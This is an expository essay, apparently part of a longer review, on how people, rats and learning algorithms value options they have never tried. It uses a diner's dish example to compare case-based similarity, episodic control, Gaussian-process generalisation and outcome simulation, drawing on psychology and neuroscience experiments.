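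For example, one student saw that house prices in North Holland had risen by 15.9% a year. She bet on South Holland if Limburg prices had risen by only 6%, but switched to North Brabant when the Limburg figure reached about 19.8%, so a change of 13.8 points removed her preference. If a fall of 6.9 points in the North Holland figure would have done the same, the North Holland case would have twice as much weight in her decision as the Limburg case, in the opposite direction. The method measures how much more similar a case is to one bet than to the other.

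The weights fell in the order the researchers expected. Good news about apartments in Utrecht favoured the North Brabant apartments most, followed by good news about houses in Limburg. Good news about houses in North Holland tended to favour the South Holland houses. All but one of the theory's predictions held. In the test that failed, the weight of a case depended on which other cases the student had seen, which can't happen if people simply add up their cases.

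Together, the experiments give moderate support to the idea that people weigh past results by similarity, and weaker support to the exact formula. The researchers showed people the cases on a screen, so they didn't test whether people look for similar cases in their own memories.

### When one good memory beats a plan

Lengyel and Dayan argued in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* that single memories are the best guide when an agent has very little experience, even though a world model could combine all of that experience.

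In one simulation, agents had to make a series of choices before receiving a reward. Each action led to one of several next situations, with probabilities the agents didn't know. One agent estimated those probabilities and planned ahead, but its calculations contained random errors to represent the limits of working memory. Another agent stored any sequence of actions that had led to an unusually large reward. When it returned to a situation for which it had stored a sequence, it repeated the best one. This strategy is called *episodic control*.

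Episodic control did better than error-prone planning early in learning. Planning errors matter more at this stage because the planner has too little evidence to tell good actions clearly from bad ones. Suppose two routes are really worth 2 and 6. After a few trips, the planner's estimates might be 3.5 and 4.5, and a planning error that lowered the better route's estimate by 2 points would make it choose the wrong one. After many trips, its estimates are close to 2 and 6, and the same error would not change its choice.

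Lengyel and Dayan propose that an agent should start by relying on single memories (episodic control), move on to planning, and end with stored values. In their simulations, episodic control outperformed planning for longer when each action could lead to more situations, which made planning harder. They did not simulate an agent with stored values, relying instead on Daw, Niv and Dayan's argument that such values are poor early in learning.

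How long the lead lasts also depends on how many errors the planner makes, a number Lengyel and Dayan chose themselves. The episodic agent hardly improved with further experience because it kept repeating whichever sequence had once turned out well, even by luck. *Why might animals remember?* reports a similar result from Zeng and colleagues, who compared three learning programs. The one with episodic control learned fastest but explored less and got stuck on mediocre solutions. The program that replayed old episodes to train its stored values did better in the long run.

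Episodic control of this kind works for rare options. For unprecedented ones, it has no sequence to repeat. To grade those, a program has to combine the values of nearby cases, as the diner did for D. Neural Episodic Control, a game-playing program from 2017, did this with the formula

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢQᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sum covers only the stored cases of action *a* that are nearest to the present situation *s*. Each Qᵢ is the value stored with a case, and closer cases get larger weights wᵢ. If the diner used only the two dishes nearest to D, she would average B and C and get 7. If she used the six nearest meals, five would be meals of B, and she would get 6.3.

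Psychologists have a similar model of human choice, called instance-based learning theory. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, describe how it works. The agent retrieves cases that at least partly match its present situation and blends their results. Cases also fade. The activation of a case, which determines how strongly it counts, is

A = ln Σ (t − tⱼ)^(−δ) + noise

Here t is the present time, the tⱼ are the times at which the agent used the case, and δ sets how fast the case fades. Without the noise, the weight of a case is e raised to the power A, the sum inside the logarithm. If δ is 0.5, a meal the diner last thought about 1 day ago has a weight of 1. After 4 days the weight is 0.5, and after 100 days it is 0.1.

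Fading helps an agent keep up with a changing world, but it puts rare options at a disadvantage. If the diner ate C, the best meal of her life, 100 days ago and A, an ordinary meal, yesterday, C counts a tenth as much as A before she considers similarity. Samuel's checkers program lost rare positions from its memory in much the same way.

### Evidence that people use single memories

Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022), in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, tested whether people use memories of single events as well as running averages when they make repeated choices. They designed a card game in which the two favor different choices. They ran the game online with 254 people and repeated it with another 223.

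On each turn, participants chose between cards from two decks of different colours and won between $0 and $1. The lucky deck paid 63 cents on average and the other paid 37 cents. Which deck was lucky changed every so often. Each card also showed a picture of an object. If a participant chose a card, its object could appear on a card once more, between 9 and 30 turns later, and that card would pay the same amount as before. Participants could therefore go by a deck's recent average or by their memory of a single card.

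People chose the lucky deck more often, and they also preferred objects that had paid well the one time they had chosen them. The researchers then looked at turns on which the deck and the memory of the object supported different choices, such as when an object that had paid badly appeared on a card from the lucky deck. People followed the single memory more often when the lucky deck changed every 10 turns on average than when it changed every 20, although the difference was small. They also relied more on single memories when the deck averages were especially uncertain. Choices that followed a single memory took longer, perhaps because recalling an event takes more time than using an average.

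This fits Lengyel and Dayan's argument that single memories are most useful when other estimates are poor. Theoretical work by Gershman and Daw (2017), cited by Nicholas and colleagues, also suggests a role for individual episodes when an agent has little experience of a task. *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus* (Iyer, 2025) links choices based on a single experience to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events. But in the card game, a remembered object was identical to the one on offer, so participants had to recognise it but didn't need to judge how similar it was to anything else.

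Nicholas and Mattar, in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events*, came closer to testing how people value something new. In each round, people saw six pictures, such as a blue butterfly, each with a number of points won or lost. After a distracting task, they could accept or reject offers such as "blue" or "animal", each worth the total of all the pictures that fitted it. They had never received points for "blue" itself, so they could either add up the points from the matching pictures when the offer came or keep a running total for every feature while watching.

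Evidence from five experiments with 535 people favoured the idea that people add up their memories when they choose, rather than keeping running totals. In the first experiment, people made the right decision 63.6% of the time in one sample and 60.8% in another, against 50% for guessing. They later recalled nearly two-thirds of the pictures. Their choices matched the points they remembered slightly better than the points the pictures had actually carried, which suggests that they were using their memories, including the mistaken ones. If they had kept running totals, pictures they later forgot would still have influenced their choices.

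That difference was modest, about 1.3 times its margin of uncertainty in the first sample and 1.5 times in the second. People also took longer to decide in rounds where they recalled more pictures. The researchers found no consistent link between decision time and the number of pictures that fitted the offer, though they had expected one. They think people recall pictures broadly and then pick out the relevant ones. Doubling the number of features from two to four hardly affected performance, although it would have doubled the work of keeping running totals.

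In later experiments, people were told in half of the rounds which kind of offer to expect. They relied on individual memories when they didn't know in advance which features would matter. Cases have an advantage over stored values here. Someone who remembers a restaurant's menu can work out whether a vegan friend would find anything to eat there, but someone who has kept only an overall value for the restaurant can't.

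These results show that people can work out the value of a new kind of offer from single events. However, the rules of the task told them which events were relevant and to add up the points. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide for themselves which events are relevant and how to combine them.

### Where the similarity function comes from

The main objection to the case-based view is that a new option's grade depends mostly on the similarity function, which the theory doesn't explain. In the diner's example, D's average is 4 if it is similar only to A and 8 if it is similar only to C, and she can get any grade in between by choosing suitable similarities. Working out which cases are relevant to D, and by how much, is most of the problem of grading it.

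One reply is that economists can infer the similarity function from people's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that this is possible, and Bleichrodt and colleagues showed it in practice. This makes the theory testable, because similarity weights measured in one set of choices should also predict other choices. But it doesn't help the diner, because she needs the function to make her choice, and an observer can only infer it afterwards.

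Another reply is that similarity comes from shared features. In a model by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which Grosskopf and colleagues simplified for their experiment, two things are more similar the more features they share and less similar the more features only one of them has. Features that only the first thing has can have a different weight from features that only the second has, so similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. For example, people may say that cats are very like tigers without saying that tigers are very like cats. A simple distance can't capture this because it is the same in both directions.

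But counting shared features requires a list of features and a weight for each. Grosskopf and colleagues gave all five market conditions equal weight, although only three affected profits in any market, and participants had no way of knowing which three. With equal weights, a case that matched on only two relevant conditions would count as less similar than one that matched on one relevant condition and both irrelevant ones. The diner's two features may also be the wrong ones to compare, because she might enjoy food for its texture or saltiness, which her chart leaves out.

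An agent may be able to learn which cases to count as similar. In most versions of instance-based learning theory, the researcher lists the relevant features and decides how to compare them. Poovendran and colleagues built a system, AIBL, that instead compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to describe a text, image or other input. The network produces similar lists for inputs it treats as alike. On the tasks where Poovendran and colleagues tested both approaches, accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher with embeddings than with hand-chosen features.

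AIBL also handles two situations in which similarity alone fails. First, even the nearest cases may be very different from the new one. An ordinary system blends them anyway and gives an answer that looks no different from a well-supported one. AIBL sets a minimum similarity, and if no active case reaches it, the system puts the new case in a separate store and keeps it out of ordinary decisions until enough similar ones have turned up. Second, two inputs can look almost the same but have very different results, as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one can. AIBL keeps such cases apart instead of merging them as duplicates.

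Both measures protect the system from bad comparisons, but neither provides a grade for an unprecedented option. An agent that finds no close enough case needs another source for its grade. In the model by Gilboa and colleagues, an agent weighs both similar cases and general theories about how the world works, and it relies almost entirely on the theories when a problem is unlike anything in its memory.

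People can also shift from general theories to similar past cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Stock Exchange stayed closed for several days. The day before it reopened, an analyst predicted that share prices would fall by 7%, based on how they had fallen after earlier attacks such as Pearl Harbor, and he was nearly right. The usual theories of share prices would have given such an attack a very low probability, so he had little reason to trust them about what came next, and a few loosely similar cases were a better guide.

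Another reply is that similarity should depend on the task. Pearl Harbor is a good comparison for predicting share prices but a poor one for designing airport security. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* argues that old memories can conflict with new information, and that keeping track of the current context helps an agent retrieve the right ones. This is plausible, and it explains why storing cases in detail is useful. But the agent then has to learn which details matter in which context, which requires even more knowledge that isn't in any single case.

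The most promising answer is therefore that agents learn to judge similarity by finding out which features go with good and bad results. An agent that does this has already begun to learn a general rule. For instance, if it has learned that sweetness matters twice as much as spice, it could use that knowledge to grade D directly, rather than only to choose between old meals.

Doing so would also remove a limit that averaging imposes. However the diner weights her past meals, their average score must fall between 4 and 8, the lowest and highest scores she has ever given. If she likes both spice and sweetness, a dish with plenty of each might be better than anything she has eaten, but she couldn't predict that from a weighted average of her old scores.

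## Third view: experience teaches a general rule that covers new options

Samuel's second checkers program graded new boards by a rule about their features, and the diner can try to grade dish D the same way.

### A rule fitted to three dishes

The simplest learned function starts from a base score and adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. The diner can work out the amounts from the dishes she has eaten. B is 0.6 units spicier than A, equally sweet and 2 points better, so a unit of spice is worth 2/0.6 = 3.33 points. C is 0.6 units sweeter than A, equally spicy and 4 points better, so a unit of sweetness is worth 6.67. A dish with neither would score 2, and her rule is

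V = 2 + 3.33 · spice + 6.67 · sweetness

Plotted above her chart of spice and sweetness, this rule forms a tilted plane that passes exactly through her scores for A, B and C. It gives D a value of 2 + 2.67 + 5.33 = 10, higher than anything she has eaten. Her twenty meals of A no longer lower D's grade, because one exact score sets the plane's height at A just as well as twenty do. But the rule can't be right for every dish, because it gives a grade of 12, on a scale that stops at 10, to a dish with as much spice and sweetness as possible.

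Under this rule, spice improves a sweet dish as much as a savoury one. She has never eaten food that was both spicy and sweet, so she has no evidence for this. Statisticians say that two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. She can allow for an interaction by adding a term, k · spice · sweetness. For any number k, she can adjust the rest of the rule so that it still fits A, B and C perfectly, and D's value then becomes 10 + 0.36k.

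| k | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 3.33 · spice + 6.67 · sweetness | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| −25 | 1 + 8.33 · spice + 11.67 · sweetness − 25 · spice · sweetness | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| −50 | 13.33 · spice + 16.67 · sweetness − 50 · spice · sweetness | 4 | 6 | 8 | −8 |

All three rules fit her 26 meals exactly, yet D could be the best dish of her life or one of the worst. More meals of A, B or C wouldn't help. A dish with 0.5 of each feature could, because the first rule values it at 7 and the second at 4.75. But if her enjoyment of a dish varies by a couple of points between visits, she would have to eat it several times to tell those two rules apart.

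The problem gets worse with more features. The 16 features that Samuel's program used at any one time form 120 pairs, and the features in any pair might interact. An agent therefore has to favour some rules over others before it looks at its data. If it favours rules without interactions, it will value D at 10, but it didn't learn that preference from the three dishes.

### A rule that reports its own uncertainty

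A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that assigns probabilities to a range of possible rules, giving more to those in which similar options have similar values. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* describes how the method uses past rewards to make a prediction for any option, including untried ones. Each prediction includes an expected reward and a measure of how uncertain that expectation is.

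The diner has to supply some assumptions first. Suppose that before eating anything she expects every dish to score 0 (the *prior mean*), and that her scores contain no random variation. Suppose also that the correlation between the values of two dishes is exp(−distance/0.6), the formula she used for similarity when she graded D from past cases. The Gaussian process then estimates D as

0.032 × 4 + 0.286 × 6 + 0.286 × 8 = 4.1

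This is well below the similarity-weighted average of 6.3 because the three weights add up to only about 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the prior mean of 0. If she had expected new dishes to score 6, the average of the three she knows, her estimate for D would be 6.5. A has very little weight because B and C are closer to D and already provide most of the information A provides about it.

The estimate of 4.1 for D is still very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 88% of what it was before she ate anything, so she has learned very little about D from her three dishes. If the standard deviation started at 5 points, it is now 4.4, and there is about a two-thirds chance that D's real value lies between −0.3 and 8.6.

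A's value is 4 and D's estimate is 4.1, but the diner should treat the two dishes differently because she knows what she will get from A, whereas D might be better than C. If she'll be eating at this restaurant for years, finding a new favourite is worth risking one bad dinner. A common way to act on this is to add some multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate and choose the highest total. Adding one standard deviation gives D 8.6, which beats C's 8, so she orders D. Adding half gives D 6.3, so she orders C. Someone picking wild mushrooms should subtract uncertainty instead. An agent that stores only the number 4.1 can't make any of these distinctions.

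The uncertainty estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The 0.6 in the correlation formula is a *length-scale*, which sets how far a score carries over to other dishes. *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* (Schulz, 2019) gives an example in which two options a distance of 2 apart have almost unrelated values if the length-scale is 0.5, but a correlation of about 0.5 if it is 2. With a length-scale of 0.1, the diner's estimate for D would be almost exactly 0 and she would be as uncertain as when she started. With a length-scale of 6, her estimate would be 7.0, with only 35% of the initial standard deviation left. A length-scale that was far too long would therefore make her unjustifiably confident about D.

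The calculation looks a lot like grading by cases, since it multiplies past scores by weights and adds them up. *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization* describes the method as predicting a new item's reward from the rewards of all the others, weighted by similarity. The plane does this too, because its value for D is B + C − A, or 6 + 8 − 4 = 10. But it gives A a negative weight, which an average can't do, so an average could never put D above 8.

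### Searching where good options cluster

In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) tested whether people value untried options in this way. Participants looked for rewards among as many as 121 options, such as the tiles of a grid, and had far too few choices to try them all. Options near each other tended to give similar rewards, so a high reward on one tile was a reason to expect more from its neighbours. Some of these reward patterns were artificial, and others came from natural environments.

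They then compared 27 models of how people chose. For most participants, the best fit was a Gaussian process that added a bonus for uncertainty, as in the diner's calculation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account of the study, *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, describes that bonus as a simulation of curiosity, since it made the model try unknown tiles. People also tended to generalise less far than the real pattern of rewards justified. Wu and colleagues found this could sometimes be an advantage, perhaps because someone who generalises too far may avoid a whole region after one poor tile.

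Later studies examined more closely how uncertainty affects what people try. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, participants made 25 choices in each round on a similar grid of 64 tiles. The researchers report that dopamine depletion increased directed exploration, which means choosing options because they are uncertain, but did not make choices more random. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people chose which of two tables to learn about. The difference in uncertainty between the tables predicted their choices better than how much they could expect to learn from each table or how often they had already seen it.

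The grid is much simpler than a menu because a tile's only feature is its position. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* describes an experiment in which participants could also use the options' visual similarity. They first trained until they could match the images equally well in both versions of the task, and the researchers applied the same model to each version. In the hippocampal study, people generalised both by how close objects were and by which objects they tended to encounter one after another as they moved around. People can therefore use more than one kind of similarity, although the experimenters still decided which kinds would be useful.

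Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) provide evidence from outside the laboratory in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*. They analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of an online food delivery service. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which appears to use the same orders, reports that they came from 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities over two months in 2018. No customer could have tried more than a tiny fraction of these restaurants.

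Schulz and colleagues found that customers sought out restaurants they were uncertain about and used a restaurant's features to generalise from places they already knew. Customers also explored more or less depending on the average quality of restaurants in their city. They were paying for real meals, so these results are more relevant to the diner than results from grid tasks. But customers could see star ratings and prices, and nobody assigned them restaurants at random. Someone who orders from a new place may be relying on other people's experience as well as on a rule learned from her own.

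### Learning whether new things tend to be good

The diner assumed a prior mean of 0 for her Gaussian process. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people learn the prior mean from other options they have met in the same environment. If every dish at a restaurant has been excellent, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be excellent too.

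In their first experiment, 14 students played farmers who planted crops on six planets. Most crops paid on some planets, and few did on others. On each of 60 turns per planet, a student saw a crop, rated how likely it was to pay and then found out whether it had. New crops kept replacing old ones. The more often earlier crops had paid on a planet, the higher the students rated a crop they had never seen. When they had to choose between two crops, they picked the better one 68% of the time, so they weren't just giving every crop on a planet the same rating.

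Gershman and Niv's model explains this with two levels of learning. If a planet's crops pay with an average probability of b, the estimate for one crop is

(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

Here C is the number of times the farmer has tried the crop, R is the number of times it paid, and ρ is higher when the planet's crops are more alike. For a new crop, R and C are both 0, so the estimate is b. If ρ is 5, one failure lowers a new crop's estimate only to 0.63 on a planet where b is 0.75, and one success raises it only to 0.38 on a planet where b is 0.25. The farmer doesn't know b on arrival, so the model averages over all possible values of b, giving more weight to those that fit the results so far.

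Gershman and Niv show that, when b is known, this is the same calculation as updating a stored value that starts at b, with a learning rate that shrinks as the crop becomes familiar. A value table could therefore contain a sensible value for an untried option if a more general rule set the starting value. The model also predicted the students' ratings better than versions in which every crop started at 0 or some other fixed value.

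In a second experiment, 15 students visited 12 planets and chose on every turn between the current crop and a reference crop, which always had a 50% chance of reward. Other crops gave a reward 75% of the time on good planets and 25% of the time on bad ones. Students were more likely to try a new crop when earlier crops on the planet had done well. They were also somewhat optimistic about new crops. Even when earlier crops had given a reward only 20% of the time, students chose a new one on more than 40% of its first appearances. As they got to know a bad planet better, they spent less time testing its crops. The model reproduced most of this, but it predicted that students would choose new crops on bad planets more often than they did.

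The same idea could explain why animals sometimes seek out new things and sometimes avoid them. Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach something new, but they may go two or three days without eating familiar food because it is in an unfamiliar container. Gershman and Niv suggest that an animal's reaction depends on what its surroundings have taught it to expect. Rats are less willing to approach new things after electric shocks, and laboratory rats like novelty more than wild rats, which have probably had more unpleasant experiences.

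This explanation is neat, but the experiments involved only 29 students, and the animal results come from earlier studies that weren't designed to test it. It also may not cover every case. In one of those earlier studies, newly hatched chicks preferred tones that researchers had played to them in the egg, and it is hard to see what reward the tones could have predicted.

Gershman and Niv accept that a model based on stored cases could make the same predictions as theirs if it had the right similarity function. That function would have to treat crops on the same planet as alike, so it would contain the general rule in another form.

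### Adding up the parts of an idea

Even a strange idea is usually made of familiar parts, so an evaluator could grade it by combining the values of those parts, much as the diner's plane adds up spice and sweetness. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, proposes that the human brain does roughly this with every thought. He uses *valence* for the brain's immediate assessment of a thought as good or bad. If someone imagines a teddy bear on her bed, the valence of that thought combines her valences for that bear, for teddy bears in general, for fuzzy things and for things on her bed. The weight of each depends on which of these she is paying attention to.

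On this view, people can react instantly to an idea that nobody has had before. Byrnes describes the combination both as additive and as a kind of weighted average. The difference matters for a dish like D, because only a sum could make it better than both of its parts.

Byrnes raises an obvious objection himself. The more someone dislikes X, the more she will probably like the thought "I will fight against X". Yet X is part of that thought, so disliking X should make the thought less attractive. The same problem arises with "X is about to end" and "X is false".

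His first reply is that X as an object of righteous anger is a separate concept with a positive valence. This isn't very convincing as it stands, because the separate concept serves the same purpose as the diner's interaction term. If the theory can add a concept whenever two parts combine unexpectedly, it can fit any reaction. To predict reactions, it would have to specify in advance which combinations get their own concept.

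In June 2026, Byrnes revised this part of the argument to make it more specific. He now distinguishes the brain's learned guess about a thought's valence from its final valence. Only the guess is roughly a sum. Innate drives can overrule it, which is how he explains the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat. He explains the thought of avoiding traffic differently, suggesting that the person may mostly be picturing clear roads, which she likes, or may be switching between the traffic jam and relief at having escaped it. He says he hasn't worked out all the details.

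This reply is better because it limits the exceptions to thoughts that trigger an innate drive, but it makes the theory depend on an account of what those drives respond to. It also relies heavily on the rest of the mind to work out what an option involves. A person may like two cleaning products and still hate the idea of mixing them, because she knows the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Her evaluator can get this right by adding up parts only if she is already thinking about the gas.

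Gershman and Niv's first experiment provides some evidence against a very simple additive model they considered, in which a crop's value is the planet's value plus the crop's own. In that model, the planet gets credit for only part of the reward, so a completely new crop should never seem better than the planet's average. The students' ratings didn't follow that pattern. This doesn't rule out adding in general, because a sum that gave every new crop a small positive starting value might fit better.

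### What a network returns far from its data

Many machine-learning programs use a neural network as their learned function. A network can represent very complicated interactions, so many more rules could fit its training data than could fit the diner's three dishes. Researchers commonly expected networks to give erratic and overconfident answers to inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a more orderly pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), though the image and text networks they tested were small by the standards of 2026.

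They trained networks on eight datasets and then gave them less familiar inputs, such as noisy images or sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained another model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do this, the closer the original network's predictions came to a constant, usually one near the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a network trained to predict rewards by minimising squared error, that best guess is the average reward in training. If the pattern held for a problem as small as the diner's, a network trained on her 26 meals would value a very strange dish at about 4.5.

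Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the way a network processes its input. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by learned weights and adds constants. The weights suit the patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches them poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the constants mostly determine the output.

This can make a program cautious without anyone teaching it to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a program earned 1 point for correctly naming the object in an image, lost 4 for a wrong name, and got 0 for declining to answer. There were ten possible names, so the average reward for choosing any one of them in training was 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the images became noisier, the program's predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every name and stayed near 0 for declining, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier,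 which had learned only to pick the most likely name, almost never declined.

The program became cautious only because declining had the best average in training. An agent that had eaten only shop-bought mushrooms would have a high average for mushrooms, so the same drift would lead it to give a poisonous one a good grade.

The drift towards the constant doesn't always happen, either. When Kang and colleagues altered images specifically to fool a network, its predictions moved further away from it. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckled noise made it guess higher ages, possibly because it had learned from its training photographs to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles and applied that rule to the noise.

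A network that outputs a single value also gives no sign that it has drifted. It might give 4.5 both to a dish that resembles mediocre ones in its training data and to a dish unlike any in that data. Some of the networks Kang and colleagues tested predicted a standard deviation as well as an average, and in their examples with handwritten digits and small photographs, the predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs became less familiar.

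## Fourth view: the outcome is worked out first and valued afterwards

Suppose the diner also cooks. She learns that the sweetness in dish D comes from honey, which the kitchen fries with the chilli over a high flame. She knows that honey burns easily and that burnt sugar is bitter, so she expects a bitter sauce. Her chart of spice and sweetness does not include bitterness, and nothing she has eaten at this restaurant was bitter.

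On this view, an agent uses its world model to break a new option into parts and predict what they will do together, then evaluates the predicted result. The diner's evaluator only has to grade a hot, bitter sauce, not dish D as such. This helps with a problem that the general rule left open, since none of her meals showed what happens when spice and sweetness are combined. Knowing how honey behaves in a pan is evidence about how they combine, even though it isn't evidence about what she likes.

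### Imagining tea jelly

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) cite an experiment by Barron, Dolan and Behrens as an apparently pure case of valuing something with a world model. The researchers made 13 new foods by combining familiar ones that the 19 participants had never tasted together, such as tea and jelly, beetroot and custard, or avocado and raspberry. Participants saw the new foods but could not taste or smell them. They then chose between pairs of these foods in a brain scanner. They had agreed to eat whatever they picked on one randomly selected turn.

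After the scan, the researchers used an auction to measure how much each food was worth to each person. The bidder names the most she would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the food at that price. Her best strategy is to bid exactly what the food is worth to her, because a higher bid could make her overpay and a lower one could lose her the food at a price she would have accepted.

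While people were choosing, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with the value of the food they chose. To find out how the brain valued a food the person had never tasted, the researchers used *repetition suppression*, the tendency of brain cells to respond less to something they have just responded to. If people imagine tea jelly by using the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after they think of tea than just after they think of avocado.

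For this part, each person worked with two of the new foods and tasted the four ingredients beforehand. They learned abstract shapes that stood for each food, so that the researchers could prompt them to imagine a food without showing it. In the first of three 20-minute sessions, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus did indeed respond less to a new food after one of its own ingredients than after an ingredient of the other food.

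The medial prefrontal cortex also responded less to tea after jelly than after avocado. Tea and jelly aren't much alike, so the researchers inferred that people had linked the two by activating both memories at once when they first imagined the mixture. Across all three sessions, the link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the ingredients. The correlation was 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus.

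A second group of 19 people tasted each new food once before the scan, and their brains showed weaker signs of combining ingredients. In the first group, those signs faded in later sessions even though nobody had tasted anything new, but the activity that tracked value did not. Either one taste or enough imagining seems to give the brain a representation of the new food that it can reuse without rebuilding it.

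The similarity between tea jelly and tea probably doesn't explain why the brain responded less to the second of the two. The resemblance should be at least as obvious to people who had tasted the mixture, and they showed less suppression. This is a good argument, although the groups were small and one of the differences between them fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Researchers also disagree about why repetition weakens the signal, which reflects blood oxygen and combines the activity of many cells.

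The imaging can't show how people arrived at the grade. Someone who valued tea and jelly separately and then averaged the two values would also have both memories active at once. The link with the value of the mixture, rather than the values of its ingredients, is some evidence that people graded the mixture as a whole, but it is a correlation across fewer than 20 people.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

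A *revaluation test* is a more direct way to find out whether an animal grades outcomes at the moment of choice. The researcher changes what an outcome is worth to the animal and checks whether its behaviour changes before it has experienced the new worth. One way is to let a rat eat its fill before testing it with the lever, but a rat that has finished many meals may already know what food is like on a full stomach. A stricter test uses a bodily state the animal has never been in. Salt deficiency works well, because laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food.

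Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared before salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, was squirted into the rat's mouth. Another came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. Touching the levers didn't affect any of this. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

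After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they kept ignoring the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more excitable.

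Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again and reacted with pleasure, licking their lips and paws. Overnight they drank about 21 millilitres of a milder salt solution, compared with less than 3 in their normal state. Once they had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, again before they had tasted the strong solution in that state.

Past rewards alone can't explain this. All the rats' experiences with that lever had been bad, so its stored value and any average of similar cases would both be negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever signalled salt, separately from how unpleasant the salt had been, and valued salt according to what their bodies now needed. However, Robinson and Berridge point out that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive.

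### Rats that had to taste first

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In experiments Bernard Balleine published in 1992, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. He then fed the rats well and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered food. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when full. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while well fed pressed more when hungry only if they had already eaten the pellets while hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the result for rats that went from hungry to well fed.

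Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, because the animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in each bodily state. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a version in which rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for dry food pellets. Before this training, some of the rats had tried both foods while hungry and others while thirsty. When the researchers later made all the rats thirsty, only those that had tried the foods while thirsty strongly preferred the sugar-water lever.

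The same thing happened when rats drank sugar water and researchers then made them ill. In several experiments, the rats kept pressing the lever for sugar water unless they had tasted it again and found it now disgusted them. In an older maze experiment that Dayan and Berridge discuss, rats trained while thirsty kept running to the water when hungry, until they had a chance to eat the food in the maze while hungry.

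Tasting isn't always necessary, however. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for salt water. When they were hungry instead of thirsty, they worked harder for the sugar water straight away. Robert Rescorla also published evidence against the claim that rats must taste a food again after it has made them ill. Still, it is puzzling that rats know in advance that salt will be good when they lack it, yet often have to taste sugar water when thirsty to learn that it is good then.

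### Reconciling the two results

Dayan and Berridge mainly suggest that the experiments measured different things. Approaching a lever that predicts salt is a reaction to a cue. The cue brings the taste to mind, and the animal's bodily state turns that taste directly into attraction or disgust. Pressing a lever to earn food is an action chosen for its result, and it may depend on a remembered estimate of how good the result was.

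The two kinds of behaviour seem to use the brain differently. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue from making rats work harder for food (*Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*). Dayan and Berridge report that incentive learning continues normally under such a drug. They also cite an experiment in which rats changed their behaviour towards salt after surgeons had removed their cortex, the outer part of the brain usually associated with planning. The salt reaction may therefore be quite simple and partly inborn.

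However, salt-deprived rats have also pressed more on a lever that had earlier given them salt, which looks like an action chosen for its result. Robinson and Berridge reply that this lever was also a cue for salt. They may be right, but nearly any lever is a cue for what it delivers, so the distinction needs an independent test before it can explain which rats will have to taste first.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed another explanation, based on their theory that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. A rat in a new state may be able to work out the food's new value, but it is unsure of its answer because the state is new. The old stored value seems more certain, so the brain uses that instead. Tasting the food removes the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge add that predictions from cues may be less uncertain, since they don't require the animal to work out whether its action causes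 the outcome.

Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only known food that can be either a punishment or a reward, depending on the state of the body. Wild animals do run short of salt, so they could have evolved to recognise it as valuable before they first need it. Rats and people may not have a similar inborn reaction to every outcome they can imagine.

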